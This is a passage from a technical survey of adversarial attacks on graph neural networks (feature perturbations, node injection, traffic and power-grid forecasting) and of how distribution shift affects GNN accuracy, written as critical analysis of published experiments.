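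How the continuous attack compares with word flips also depends on whether the features are row-normalised. Spread evenly, the continuous attack's budget moves each Cora paper by a distance of 0.19. Adding five words to a 20-word paper moves it by 2.2 without row normalisation, so the continuous attack is much gentler per paper. With row normalisation, the same five words move the paper by only 0.1, so the continuous attack is about twice as strong.

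An inconsistency in Mafi and colleagues' paper suggests that an attack's effect depends heavily on details beyond the dataset and budget. Under SepAttack with a budget of 10, an undefended GCN on Cora keeps 65.4% accuracy in one experiment and 16.0% in another. On CiteSeer the two figures are 62.1% and 15.4%, while on PubMed they are almost equal, at 42.4% and 40.6%. The experiments use different training splits, and the paper doesn't comment on the gap. Row normalisation in only one of the experiments might explain it, since it would greatly shrink the 0/1 features of Cora and CiteSeer.

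### Do the perturbations work on other architectures?

An attack is less of a threat if it only works on the network it was computed for, because an outsider rarely has that network. Mafi and colleagues computed perturbations on a GCN and applied them unchanged to four other architectures trained on the same data: GAT, GraphSAGE, APPNP and JKNet. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GraphSAGE processes a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours. APPNP makes a prediction for each node, then spreads the predictions along the links. JKNet combines the outputs of all its layers. The transfer ratio is the drop in accuracy on the new network divided by the drop on the GCN.

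On Cora-ML and PubMed, SepAttack's ratios are between 97.5% and 103.8%, and those of PGD and FGM are within six percentage points of 100%. The ratios are lower on the graphs with 0/1 features.

| Dataset | Attack | GAT | GraphSAGE | APPNP | JKNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | SepAttack | 50 | 27 | 52 | 73 |
| Cora | FGM | 77 | 70 | 70 | 91 |
| Cora | PGD | 79 | 75 | 76 | 92 |
| CiteSeer | SepAttack | 22 | 31 | 20 | 43 |
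| CiteSeer | FGM | 63 | 75 | 57 | 86 |
| CiteSeer | PGD | 66 | 77 | 64 | 88 |

Mafi and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feature direction w₁, which different architectures share on the continuous data but not on the 0/1 data. They suggest that gradient attacks are less affected because they re-optimise at each step. This can't be the main reason, since FGM takes only one step and transfers almost as well as PGD. It seems more likely that SepAttack is fragile because it relies entirely on a single direction taken from one network's weights.

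The near-perfect ratios on the continuous graphs may also slightly overstate the attacks' effectiveness. If a perturbation makes a model assign almost every node to one class, the remaining accuracy is that class's share of the nodes, which is the same for every architecture.

### Choosing a few nodes without seeing the model

Few attackers can edit every node's features. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) consider an attacker who can take over a small number of ordinary accounts in a social network but cannot read the model's parameters or query it. The attacker may edit at most r nodes, each with at most m links, and adds the same feature change ε to each, so the only choice left is which nodes to edit.

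Ma and colleagues make this choice tractable by assuming that every ReLU unit is on or off at random, with the same probability everywhere. The expected scores are then linear in the features. If the attacker edits the set of nodes S, target j becomes misclassified when

Σ_{i ∈ S} B_ji > θ_j

B_ji is the chance that a random walk of L steps starting at j ends at i. It measures how much node i's features influence the prediction for j. The threshold θ_j is the target's margin divided by how far ε would move its score gap at full strength. For a margin of 0.3 and a full-strength effect of 6, the edited nodes' combined influence must exceed a threshold of 0.05.

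Sociologists and computer scientists use this kind of condition to model how opinions or products spread. In a linear threshold model, a person adopts a product once the combined influence of the adopters around them passes a personal threshold. Influence maximisation is the problem of picking a few initial adopters so that as many people as possible follow. Here the edited nodes correspond to the initial adopters and the misclassified nodes to the followers, except that a misclassified node doesn't cause other nodes to be misclassified.

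The reformulation doesn't make the problem easy. Finding the best set is NP-hard even when the thresholds are known, and this attacker doesn't know them because they depend on the weights. Ma and colleagues therefore treat the thresholds as random. If each is uniformly distributed over an interval whose upper end is a, maximising the expected number of errors amounts to maximising

Σ_j min( Σ_{i ∈ S} B_ji , a )

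Because of the cap a, extra influence over a node that is already misclassified adds nothing to the objective. Suppose a = 0.01, and node P has an influence of 0.03 on each of ten targets. Choosing P adds 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. A second node with influence over the same ten targets then adds nothing, while a node with an influence of 0.02 on eight other targets adds 0.08. Because returns diminish, picking the node that adds the most at each step is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value. The guarantee applies to the expected number of errors under the assumed thresholds, not to the number on a real network.

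Ma and colleagues edited 1% of the nodes, chosen from outside the best-connected 10%. On Cora, GCN accuracy fell from 85.5% to 77.6% with randomly chosen nodes, to 73.4% with the best-connected of the allowed nodes, and to 68.8% with nodes chosen by the uniform-threshold method. An earlier heuristic lowered it to 70.0%, so the theory is mainly useful for explaining why spreading the edits out works. GAT did worse than the GCN, falling from 87.7% to 55.9%, possibly because its neighbour weights depend on the features, so a node with extreme features can also attract extra weight.

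These edits were large. Ma and colleagues changed 2% of the features, or 28 of Cora's 1,433, and shifted each by 10. Cora's features are 0 or 1, so no edit to a paper's words could produce this change. For 27 nodes, its norm is about 275, which exceeds the 233 calculated above for the entire feature matrix. Ma and colleagues trained 20 GCNs of their own on labelled data from the same graph to pick the features and the direction of each shift. They call the attack black-box, but under the definitions in Jin and colleagues' survey it is gray-box, because the attacker has labels for training a surrogate.

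### GAIM: choosing nodes and edits together

*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps every edited value inside the feature's normal range and computes a separate edit for each node. It again uses a linear surrogate, for which the best edit at node i for misclassifying a nearby node j moves each feature to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its weight difference. The attack keeps only the changes with the largest effect, up to the feature budget. For word indicators, the limits are 0 and 1, so each change is a real flip.

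The edit to a node's features that works best against one neighbour may not work against another, and combining an edit that pushes towards "theory" with one that pushes towards "neural networks" could weaken both. Yang and colleagues therefore group a node's neighbours by the wrong class they would move to and score the node by the size of its largest group. The node's final edit consists of the changes that recur most often across its neighbours. The attack then selects the highest-scoring nodes, counting each victim only once.

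By changing 2% of the features on 1% of the nodes, GAIM reduced GCN accuracy from 86.3% to 67.6% on Cora, from 74.9% to 57.1% on CiteSeer and from 85.0% to 61.1% on PubMed. The edits keep feature values in range, but 2% of Cora's features is 28 words, more than a typical paper in the dataset contains, so a reader would probably notice the change.

Yang and colleagues also reran Ma and colleagues' uniform-threshold method and found it almost harmless to the GCN on Cora. It left accuracy at 83.5%, compared with 82.6% for attacks on random nodes and 68.8% in the original experiment. A smaller shift per feature would explain most of the difference between the two experiments, and would mean that the enormous edits caused much of the original damage. On GAT, the rerun method still did more damage than GAIM, leaving accuracy at 52.7% compared with 61.2%.

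When Yang and colleagues gave all the chosen nodes one shared edit, GCN accuracy on Cora was 77.7%, compared with 67.4% in the same test when each node got its own edit. Choosing features separately for each node therefore accounts for about ten of the 19 points that GAIM gains.

On the much larger Reddit graph, with 232,965 nodes, edits to one node in a thousand lowered GCN accuracy from 94.1% to 73.1% and GAT accuracy from 93.4% to 16.4%. But Reddit's features are continuous and have no natural limits, so Yang and colleagues limited the edits to the range between the smallest and largest values in the whole dataset, which allows changes far outside a particular feature's usual range. Making the same edit to randomly chosen nodes was enough to lower GAT accuracy to 44.5%. On Flickr, with limits set the same way, the GCN lost only 7.4 points.

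### Attacks on whole-graph predictions

When the network classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, the attacker edits individual nodes but has to change a single prediction for all of them together. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, choose the nodes with class activation mapping, a technique for explaining which parts of an image led to its label. It is easiest to follow for a network that averages its final node vectors h_v and applies one linear layer. The score for class c is then

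z_c = (1/n) Σ_v w_c · h_v + b_c

where w_c holds the layer's weights for class c and b_c is a constant. The score is an average of one contribution per node, so the nodes can be ranked exactly. In a molecule with four atoms that contribute 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4, the average is 0.6, and the first atom is the obvious place to start. The attack, called CAMA, edits the features or links of the top-ranked nodes and tries perturbed versions until one of them changes the label. A variant ranks nodes with gradients from every layer instead of the last layer's weights.

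Wang and colleagues object that older ways of choosing nodes to attack favour well-connected ones. On MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, atoms chosen by the usual centrality scores have about 3 bonds on average, compared with 2.23 for randomly chosen atoms. Edits concentrated on a few prominent atoms are easier to spot.

The ranking is an imperfect guide for an attacker because it measures how much a node contributes to the current prediction, not how much the prediction would change if the node's features changed. Changing the features of an atom with a large contribution might affect the prediction less than changing those of an atom that contributes almost nothing.

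With molecules, it can also be unclear whether a changed prediction is an error. If atom types are one-hot encoded, replacing carbon with nitrogen flips only two entries but produces a different molecule, which may really have the other label. Limiting the number of flips doesn't separate such cases from mistakes by the network.

### When the features come from text

In a text-attributed graph, each node has a text, which an encoder, often a language model, turns into the node's feature vector. The attacker can only edit the text, not change the feature matrix X directly, so the available perturbations are the differences e(t′) − e(t), where e is the encoder, t is the original text and t′ is an edited version.

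When an encoder averages word vectors, as in ogbn-arxiv, replacing one word in a 150-word abstract moves the features by 1/150 of the difference between the two word vectors. A large shift in a chosen direction takes many replacements. This formula doesn't apply to a language model, because one word such as "not" can change how the model encodes the rest of the sentence.

Attacks on feature vectors don't reliably show how vulnerable a model is to attacks on text. They can find vectors that no readable abstract would produce, and they can miss real threats because a one-word edit can change a language model's output by more than the budget used in a feature-space test. Mafi and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists one attack aimed at text-attributed graphs, WTGIA, which adds new nodes and relies on word-frequency analysis.

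### Who could edit the features?

In malicious-domain detection, attackers clearly have a motive and some access. A detector can treat internet domains as nodes, link those that share an address or an owner, and classify each one as harmless or malicious. Criminals register their own domains, so they choose the name, the site's text and many of its technical settings. If the detector uses these as features, the criminals can edit them directly. They can't change the registration date recorded by the registry, and faking years of ordinary visitors would be expensive.

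Such an attacker resembles the one in GAIM more than the one with a whole-graph budget. A criminal group may control dozens of linked domains and can use some of them to influence the label of another, but it doesn't control the rows of X that belong to banks and newspapers. It usually can't access the detector's weights either, so it has to build the attack on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the detector. Some edits also change the graph's links, which none of the feature-only experiments cover. For example, moving a site to a new address changes which domains it is connected to.

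Perturbing every row would require access to the system that computes the features, such as the database or preprocessing code. Someone with that access could often change the predictions directly, so the 76-point loss on Cora-ML is better read as a measure of the network's sensitivity than as a forecast of what an outsider could do.

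## What do feature perturbations do when the network predicts a number?

A network that predicts a number has no classification margin, so any edit that moves its output can add error. An attacker who slightly shifts the class scores of a hundred papers may change none of their labels, but shifting a hundred traffic forecasts by 1 mph changes every forecast. The error in a single prediction can also be any size. A speed forecast can be off by 5 mph or by 50, whereas a misclassified paper counts as one mistake however wrong its scores are.

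A regression attack counts as successful if it pushes the prediction error past a chosen tolerance, such as 5 mph or 4% of a grid's nominal voltage. Success also depends on the error before the attack, because a forecast already off by 4.9 mph needs only a small change to exceed a 5 mph tolerance.

### From a moved output to added error

Let f(X) be the predicted number and G the matrix of its slopes with respect to the entries of X. For a small perturbation,

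f(X + ΔX) − f(X) ≈ Σ_u Σ_j G_uj ΔX_uj

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of this sum is at most ‖G‖_F ‖ΔX‖_F, so under a budget of ‖ΔX‖_F ≤ δ the output moves by at most about δ‖G‖_F. The attacker reaches this limit with a single step of length δ along G or against it, as in FGM. If the budget instead lets each entry change by at most ε, the limit is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the slopes.

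Suppose a forecast depends on 12 past readings from each of five road sensors, and raising any one of these 60 readings by 1 mph raises the forecast by 0.02 mph. Raising all 60 by 5 mph then raises the forecast by an estimated 60 × 0.02 × 5 = 6 mph. As with classifiers, this linear estimate becomes unreliable for large changes.

How much error this adds depends on the residual r, the prediction minus the true value. If the output moves by s, the squared error goes from r² to

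(r + s)² = r² + 2rs + s²

If a feature perturbation raises the network's output by 0.5, a residual (prediction minus target) of 0.5 becomes 1.0, and the squared error quadruples from 0.25 to 1. The same change turns a residual of 0.1 into 0.6 and multiplies the squared error by 36, from 0.01 to 0.36. The absolute error rises by 0.5 in both cases, so ratios make attacks on accurate networks look especially damaging. The effect also depends on the direction of the change, since lowering the output by 0.5 when the residual is 0.5 removes the error.

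These formulas assume that the true value stays the same. It does if an attacker falsifies a traffic sensor's reading, because the cars keep driving at the same speed. If the attacker changes the system itself, for example by turning down a generator's voltage, the true value changes too, and the network can fail by changing its prediction too little.

### Falsified traffic readings

There are far fewer experiments on regression than on Cora and the other citation graphs. Several published attacks on traffic forecasting use shared datasets. The few experiments on power grids and molecules use different networks, perturbation budgets and error measures, so their results can't be ranked against each other.

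Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, attacked Graph WaveNet, a forecaster that combines layers over the road network with layers over time. It takes the last 12 five-minute speed readings from every sensor and predicts the next 12. The attacker can't know the true future speeds, so Liu and colleagues compute the loss against the network's own forecast plus small random numbers. Without the random numbers, the loss could start at zero, its minimum, and the gradient would give no direction. The attack ranks the sensors by gradient size, takes the top 10% and runs five steps of PGD on their readings.

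On PEMS-BAY, which covers 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, the mean absolute error rose from 1.98 to 6.13 mph. On METR-LA, with 207 sensors in Los Angeles, it rose from 6.35 to 7.94 mph under the strongest variant of the attack. Liu and colleagues report the PEMS-BAY result as a degradation of 67.8% because they divide the increase by the error after the attack. Relative to the original error, the increase is 211%.

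The attack changed the forecasts by more than it increased their error. On METR-LA it shifted them by 2.88 mph on average but added only 1.59 mph of error, because some of the shifts cancelled existing errors. On PEMS-BAY, where the clean forecasts were more accurate, a shift of 5.16 mph added 4.16 mph of error.

Liu and colleagues scaled speeds to between 0 and 1 and allowed changes of up to 0.5. If the scale runs from 0 to 70 mph, a reading can change by 35 mph, which hardly fits their description of the perturbation as imperceptible. With changes this large, the choice of sensors made little difference. Perturbing random sensors gave an error of 5.90 mph on PEMS-BAY, compared with 6.13 mph for the selected ones.

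Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the network's output can change. The bound is proportional to the largest change per sensor, the square root of the number of edited sensors, and a factor that includes the road graph's maximum degree raised to the number of layers. For a maximum degree of ten and two layers, the degree term alone is 100, so the bound is probably far too loose to reassure an operator. In the experiments, the error on PEMS-BAY stopped growing and fell slightly at the largest budgets.

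Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, objects that a real attacker is unlikely to control as much as 20% of a city's sensors, and would more likely want to affect one road than the network average. His attacker edits five connected sensors, and he measures the error only at those five. The table shows the mean absolute error before and after 30 steps of PGD with full access to the model. PGD could change each input value by at most 0.5, presumably on a normalised scale, since Zhang gives no unit.

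| Forecaster | METR-LA (mph) | PEMS-BAY (mph) | PeMS-D4 (vehicles per 5 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 4.0 → 8.8 | 1.9 → 6.1 | 6.2 → 28.4 |
| STGCN | 5.9 → 27.0 | 2.1 → 8.2 | 7.1 → 90.5 |
| DCRNN | 3.8 → 26.4 | 2.0 → 29.0 | 6.2 → 152.7 |
| STTN | 4.7 → 10.3 | 2.1 → 5.5 | 6.5 → 35.6 |
| STAGGCN | 6.5 → 14.4 | 2.1 → 6.7 | 6.3 → 85.1 |

On PEMS-BAY, all five forecasters are about equally accurate on clean data, but their errors under attack range from 5.5 to 29 mph, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to sensitivity. Averaging over the whole network can also obscure errors at a few sensors. An extra 4.2 mph of error at five of 325 sensors adds only 0.06 mph to the average if the other forecasts stay the same. The other forecasts may change too, since *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes perturbations at one sensor that spread through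 a large part of the graph.

### Could the readings come from real traffic?

An attacker who controls a road sensor can report any value the hardware allows, so a small cap on each change is an artificial limit. A pattern that real traffic would not produce might still expose the attack. Zhang therefore drops the cap in a second attack, which pulls the forecast towards an invented traffic jam. This attack penalises readings that differ from the average of neighbouring sensors, abrupt changes over time, and a large total change. It can also change readings from the sensors next to the five targets.

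In one example from PEMS-BAY, the attack lowered the reported speed from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, which looks like the start of ordinary congestion. Graph WaveNet then forecast 31 mph, 37 mph below the true speed of 68.1. On a five-mile road, that error would raise the estimated travel time from 4.4 to 9.7 minutes.

The penalties smooth the readings but don't enforce the conservation of vehicles. Cars that enter a stretch of road must leave it or remain on it, so an operator with vehicle counts could check the reported speeds against them. Zhang trained a detector on the differences between neighbouring sensors and on changes over time. It flagged 62% to 100% of the attacks and none of the slowest quarter of genuine inputs. In the example, the false readings were too smooth over time. The detector's results count against Zhang's argument that a forecaster can't reject these readings without also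 rejecting real congestion.

Some reported errors also depend on impossible forecasts. Under the congestion-shaped attack, STAGGCN's average error on METR-LA was 105 mph. A forecast and a real speed that are both between 0 and 80 mph can differ by at most 80 mph, so a simple range check on the output would prevent errors this large.

### Power grids, where the true answer moves

In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) attacked CANOS-PF, a GNN that approximates the equations for alternating-current power flow. From the power entering or leaving each bus (a junction of the grid) and the voltages that the generators hold, CANOS-PF predicts the remaining voltages and powers. On a 14-bus test grid, Parker kept consumer demand fixed and varied the generators' power and voltage within the grid's normal limits. He solved the physical equations for every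 adversarial input, so the inputs obey the conservation laws and each error is the difference between the model's prediction and the correct answer for that input.

Grid engineers express voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, so 0.94 means 6% below nominal. Parker first maximised the network's error and found predicted voltages off by as much as 0.08. He then looked for the smallest change to a training example that would make the network predict an acceptable voltage of at least 0.94 when the true voltage was 0.90 or lower. This search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, mostly by changing one or two inputs. In one case, changing a single generator's voltage by 0.04, to 0.97, was enough. The other 26 attempts don't prove that the network was safe there, because the solver searches only locally and may have missed a solution.

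The mean squared error was 0.0003 on the training data and 0.7 on the 87 adversarial inputs from both searches. The second error is more than 2,000 times the first, but Parker selected the adversarial inputs for their large errors, so the ratio doesn't describe the effect of an average perturbation.

In the second search, the network underestimated how far the voltage had fallen. Making the network less sensitive to its inputs could worsen this failure. Parker suggests adding more low-voltage examples to the training data, a remedy for poor coverage of legitimate operating conditions. His inputs are closer to a worst-case distribution shift than to false sensor data.

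In state estimation, a network infers a power grid's voltages from imperfect measurements, and the concern is false data. *Application of Deep Learning Methods in Monitoring and Optimization* (2023) describes a test in which five neighbouring measurements changed at random, rather than in ways an attacker chose. The GNN's mean squared error was 0.00013, compared with 0.00103 for a conventional solver. Sadeghi, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Semi-Supervised Learning over Graphs*, used worst-case changes on a 118-bus grid, but they show the results as curves without error figures.

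### Molecules and injected nodes

In *PEANUT*, Kohli and Sikdar (2026) present what they call the first systematic evaluation of node-injection attacks on graph-level regression for molecules. Their attack adds nodes and links to the molecule but does not change the original atoms' features, so it is not a pure feature attack. The new nodes have all-zero features by default.

The attacker needs to see each atom's final vector but not the network's weights. The attack stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix Z and computes the leading eigenvector of ZZᵀ, which has one entry per atom. It then links every injected node to the atoms with positive entries, using link weights proportional to those entries. In a simplified linear network, a closely related choice of link weights maximises the total change in the atoms' vectors for a given budget.

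Kohli and Sikdar tested a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' vectors without averaging them. The table shows its error, apparently the root mean squared error, before and after injecting five nodes. The last column uses random link weights.

| Dataset | Before | Eigenvector attack | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSolv | 1.113 | 2.145 | 2.277 |
| ESOL | 0.422 | 0.858 | 0.767 |
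| Lipophilicity | 0.629 | 0.861 | 0.786 |
| ZINC | 0.729 | 1.751 | 1.610 |
| AQSOL | 1.545 | 8.243 | 9.681 |

Random links did more damage than the eigenvector attack on FreeSolv and AQSOL, and on the other three datasets they added 68% to 86% as much error as the attack did. By contrast, random feature changes had almost no effect on the citation graphs in Mafi and colleagues' tests. Most of the damage from the eigenvector attack seems to come from adding nodes at all, however they are linked. The average FreeSolv molecule has fewer than nine atoms, so adding five changes it drastically, and a network that sums vectors gets larger totals than it did in training.

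The experiments also show the difference between classification and regression. Kohli and Sikdar note that their attack enlarges the change in the atoms' vectors without controlling its direction, so it can raise the score of the correct class. On the classification datasets MUTAG and IMDB-BINARY, a larger budget did not always lower accuracy further.

The attacked graphs don't represent possible molecules. The injected nodes have no element, and their fractional links ignore valence, the number of bonds an atom can form. A check for valid atoms and bonds would reject them. Such a graph has no true solubility, so the errors in the table compare the new prediction with the original molecule's value and measure how easily the output changes.

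Changing only the atom features adds no nodes, but it can still produce an impossible molecule or a real one with a different solubility. *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (2026) includes attacks on the nodes of molecular graphs, but its tasks are classification tasks, such as predicting toxicity.

Moving atoms slightly is easier to interpret, because it produces another possible arrangement whose true forces can be calculated from physics. In *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks*, Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025) search for arrangements on which a learned model of atomic forces reaches an error chosen in advance. The model need not be a GNN. They note that little is known about the actual size of such models' errors on adversarial arrangements.

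## Why does accuracy fall when the test graph differs from the training graph?

A GNN mixes each node's features with its neighbours', so a change in the links can change its predictions even if every node's features stay the same. Accuracy can also fall because the test graph contains neighbourhoods unlike any in the training data, or because the network relies on a feature that no longer predicts the label.

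### New neighbours change the classifier's input

Suppose each node in a graph belongs to class A or class B and has one feature. The feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 in class A and −1 in class B. A classifier averages the features of a node's ten neighbours and predicts A if the average is positive.

If a class A node has eight neighbours from A and two from B, the expected average is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Averaging ten independent values cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10, or about 0.32. The expected average is therefore 1.9 standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is right 97% of the time. With six same-class neighbours the expected average is 0.2, and with four it is −0.2, on the wrong side of zero. The table gives the accuracy of this classifier and two others in per cent.

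| Same-class neighbours | Neighbours only | Neighbours and the node itself, equally weighted | The node's own feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 97 | 98 | 84 |
| 6 of 10 | 74 | 82 | 84 |
| 4 of 10 | 26 | 38 | 84 |

The features have the same distribution in all three rows, so comparing the features of individual nodes in the training and test graphs would show no difference. Including the node itself in the aggregation, as a GCN does, helps only a little because the node is one of eleven inputs.

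With four same-class neighbours, the average is as informative as with six, but its sign indicates the opposite class. Predicting B when the average is positive would be right 74% of the time, but the trained rule does the opposite. Zhang and colleagues use the term "structure concept shift" for a change in how links depend on labels, P(A | Y).

Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, analyse a general version of this example. In their model, two nodes have a link with probability p if they share a class and q if they don't. Averaging over neighbours multiplies the distance between the class means by

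Γ = (p − q)/(p + q)

and divides the variance by roughly the average number of links, D. In the example, Γ is 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. The distance from a class mean to the boundary, measured in standard deviations, is therefore proportional to Γ√D. If Γ falls from 0.6 to 0.2, a node needs nine times as many neighbours to keep the same accuracy.

Baranwal and colleagues also prove that some changes in the links do little harm. They train a linear classifier on the averaged features of one graph and test it on another with different link probabilities, p′ and q′, but the same feature distributions. With high probability, the test loss is at most about

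C · exp( −(R/2) · ‖μ − ν‖ · Γ(p′, q′) )

where μ and ν are the class means, R is a cap on the size of the classifier's weights and C is a constant. The value of Γ in the training graph doesn't appear. This is because the best boundary lies halfway between the two class means, and averaging pulls both means towards that halfway point without moving it.

The theorem requires same-class links to be clearly more common than other links in both graphs. It also requires fairly dense graphs, in which the average number of links per node grows faster than the squared logarithm of the number of nodes. It does not cover the case with four same-class neighbours, because Γ is negative there and the two means have swapped sides.

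The halfway point also stays at zero only because both classes have the same link probabilities. Suppose class A nodes in the test graph have eight same-class neighbours out of ten, but class B nodes have only six. The averages now centre on 0.6 and −0.2, so the halfway point moves to 0.2. The old boundary at zero gives 97% accuracy on A and 74% on B, while a boundary at 0.2 would give 90% on both.

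### Fewer neighbours give a noisier average

Accuracy can also fall when test nodes have fewer neighbours, even if the share of same-class links stays the same. Suppose each neighbour belongs to the node's own class with probability 0.8, and the node has just one neighbour. A same-class neighbour's feature has the right sign 84% of the time, and an other-class neighbour's feature has the right sign 16% of the time. Accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16, or about 70%. With ten neighbours and the same probability, it is 93%. (The 97% above was for nodes with exactly eight same-class neighbours.) A node needs about five neighbours before their average feature predicts its class better than its own feature does.

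Here the rule is still right, but fewer neighbours provide less evidence. Retraining can't restore the missing neighbours, though it could teach the network to give more weight to a node's own features when it has few links. A GCN does some of this automatically, because a node's weight in its own sum rises as its number of links falls. If the classifier weights the node and its neighbours equally, accuracy falls from 95% with ten neighbours to 84% with one.

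In *Learning Invariant Representations of Graph Neural Networks via Cluster Generalization*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment that tested trained networks on graphs with different link probabilities. They generated 1,000 nodes in two equal classes, with 50 features drawn from a separate Gaussian distribution for each class. The training graph had two communities and 20 labelled nodes per class. Two nodes were linked with a probability of 0.5% or 0.05%, depending on whether they belonged to the same community. For testing, they lowered the 0.5% probability in steps to 0.25% and raised the 0.05% probability to 0.3%. The accuracy of GCN, GAT, APPNP and GCNII (a deeper relative of the GCN) fell substantially, although they plot the results without listing figures.

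The paper's description assigns the higher probability to links between communities, which is probably a slip, since communities normally have more links inside than outside. If so, an average node starts with 2.5 neighbours of its own class and 0.25 of other classes, and ends with 1.25 and 1.5. The same-class share drops from 91% to 45% while the total stays at about 2.75, so the experiment changes the mix of neighbours but not their average number. If the description is correct as written, the same-class share rises from 9% to 55%, which also reverses the majority.

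The result doesn't conflict with Baranwal and colleagues' theorem, because the final graph has slightly more links between classes than within them and is very sparse. All four networks use the links, so the experiment doesn't show whether they ended up less accurate than a classifier that uses only a node's own features.

### Neighbourhoods that were missing from training

Training on small graphs can leave a network's behaviour on large ones undetermined. Suppose a network has to count the links in a graph, and its output is

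a·n + b·S

where n is the number of nodes and S is the sum of their link counts. Every link adds one to the counts of two nodes, so the correct answer is S/2, with a = 0 and b = 0.5. Now suppose that every node in the training graphs has exactly three links. Then S = 3n, and any weights with a + 3b = 1.5 fit the training data perfectly. One such pair is a = 1.5 and b = 0, which ignores the links and counts nodes. On a graph of 100 nodes with six links each, the correct answer is 300, but this network outputs 150.

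More training graphs of the same kind wouldn't help, since all these solutions fit them too. Preferring small weights doesn't solve the problem either. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights is a = 0.15 and b = 0.45, which gives 285.

Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, prove a result of this kind for one-layer GNNs. If the training graphs are not varied enough, training from random initial weights ends, with probability 1, at a solution that fails on other sizes. To describe which neighbourhoods a network has covered, they define d-patterns:

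- The 0-pattern of a node is its own feature, which must come from a finite set of values.
- The d-pattern is the node's (d − 1)-pattern, together with the number of neighbours that have each (d − 1)-pattern.

If all nodes have the same feature, a node's 1-pattern is its number of links, and its 2-pattern also includes how many links each neighbour has. A GNN with d layers must give the same output for two nodes with the same d-pattern, but Yehudai and colleagues prove that a GNN with d + 2 layers can produce any chosen output for each d-pattern in a finite list. Correct outputs on the training patterns therefore do not constrain the outputs for new patterns.

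A theorem about graph-level regression follows from this. Suppose a d-layer GNN can solve a task, and every test graph contains at least one node whose d-pattern never occurs in training. Then some network with at most d + 3 layers has no error on the training distribution and an arbitrarily large error on every test graph. For node-level tasks, the possible error depends on how common the new patterns are. If 30% of the test nodes have new patterns, some network is almost perfect in training and wrong on 30% of the test nodes.

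These theorems prove that bad solutions exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Yehudai and colleagues tested whether it does by labelling random graphs with the output of a "teacher" GNN with random weights and training a "student" GNN to reproduce the labels. This guaranteed that a perfect solution for all graph sizes existed. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, with a 30% chance of a link between any two, so an average node had about 12 to 15 links. On new graphs of this size, the student's loss was practically zero.

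The loss rose as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes, where an average node has about 45 links. When Yehudai and colleagues lowered the link probability to keep the number of links per node constant, the student networks did much better on large graphs. In a separate test on 100-node graphs, the loss was lowest at a link probability of 15%, which gives about 15 links per node. The number of links per node therefore seems to matter more than the number of nodes. Deeper networks did worse on larger graphs, which fits the theory because deeper patterns are more varied and less likely to recur.

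The networks in Yehudai and colleagues' experiments add up the neighbours' vectors, so tripling a node's links can triple its hidden values. A layer that averages the vectors can't count links, but it avoids this growth, so the experiments may overstate the problem for networks that average.

On real data, the link between new patterns and lost accuracy is less clear. Yehudai and colleagues trained on the smallest half of the graphs in seven classification datasets and tested on the largest tenth. Average accuracy was 70.0% on held-out small graphs and 63.5% on large ones. They also measured how much the patterns differed between small and large graphs, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). For the three social-network datasets, the difference was about 1 and accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points. But for two molecular datasets, NCI1 and NCI109, the difference was only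 0.16 and accuracy still fell by almost 10 points, while for the protein dataset D&D it was 0.15 and accuracy rose by 5, so new patterns can't be the whole explanation. Class proportions may also differ between small and large graphs, which can raise or lower accuracy.

### Features that predict the label only in training

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, construct an example in which ordinary training relies on an unstable feature. They illustrate it with a citation network. The venue where a paper appears predicts its subject area in any dataset. Its citation count also goes with the subject area, but it depends on the environment too, meaning circumstances such as when someone collected the data. With every quantity expressed as a number, the data for paper v follow

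y_v = average of venue_u over N_v + n_v

citations_v = average of y_u over N_v + m_v + ε

where N_v contains the paper and its neighbours, n_v and m_v are independent noise with variance 1, and ε is a shift that differs between environments, with mean 0 and variance σ². The network predicts y_v as the average of θ₁·venue + θ₂·citations over N_v. The weights that don't depend on the environment are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0. Wu and colleagues prove that minimising the average squared error across environments instead gives

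θ₁ = (1 + σ²)/(2 + σ²) and θ₂ = 1/(2 + σ²)

If σ² = 1, the citation count gets a weight of 1/3. If the environments barely differ, its weight approaches 1/2.

The calculation is simplest for a paper without neighbours, where y = venue + n and citations = y + m + ε. When the two weights add up to 1, the prediction error is

−(1 − θ₂)·n + θ₂·m + θ₂·ε

with an average square of (1 − θ₂)² + θ₂²(1 + σ²), which is smallest at θ₂ = 1/(2 + σ²). The citation count is useful because it contains n, the part of the label that the venue doesn't predict. For σ² = 1, using it cuts the mean squared error from 1 to 0.67. In a new environment with ε = 4, however, the error rises to 2.33, while a network that uses only the venue still has an error of 1.

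The weights are optimal even with unlimited data from the training environments, so this failure isn't overfitting. Node-level tasks often have just one training graph, and therefore one value of ε, so the model can't learn from that graph that ε could change.

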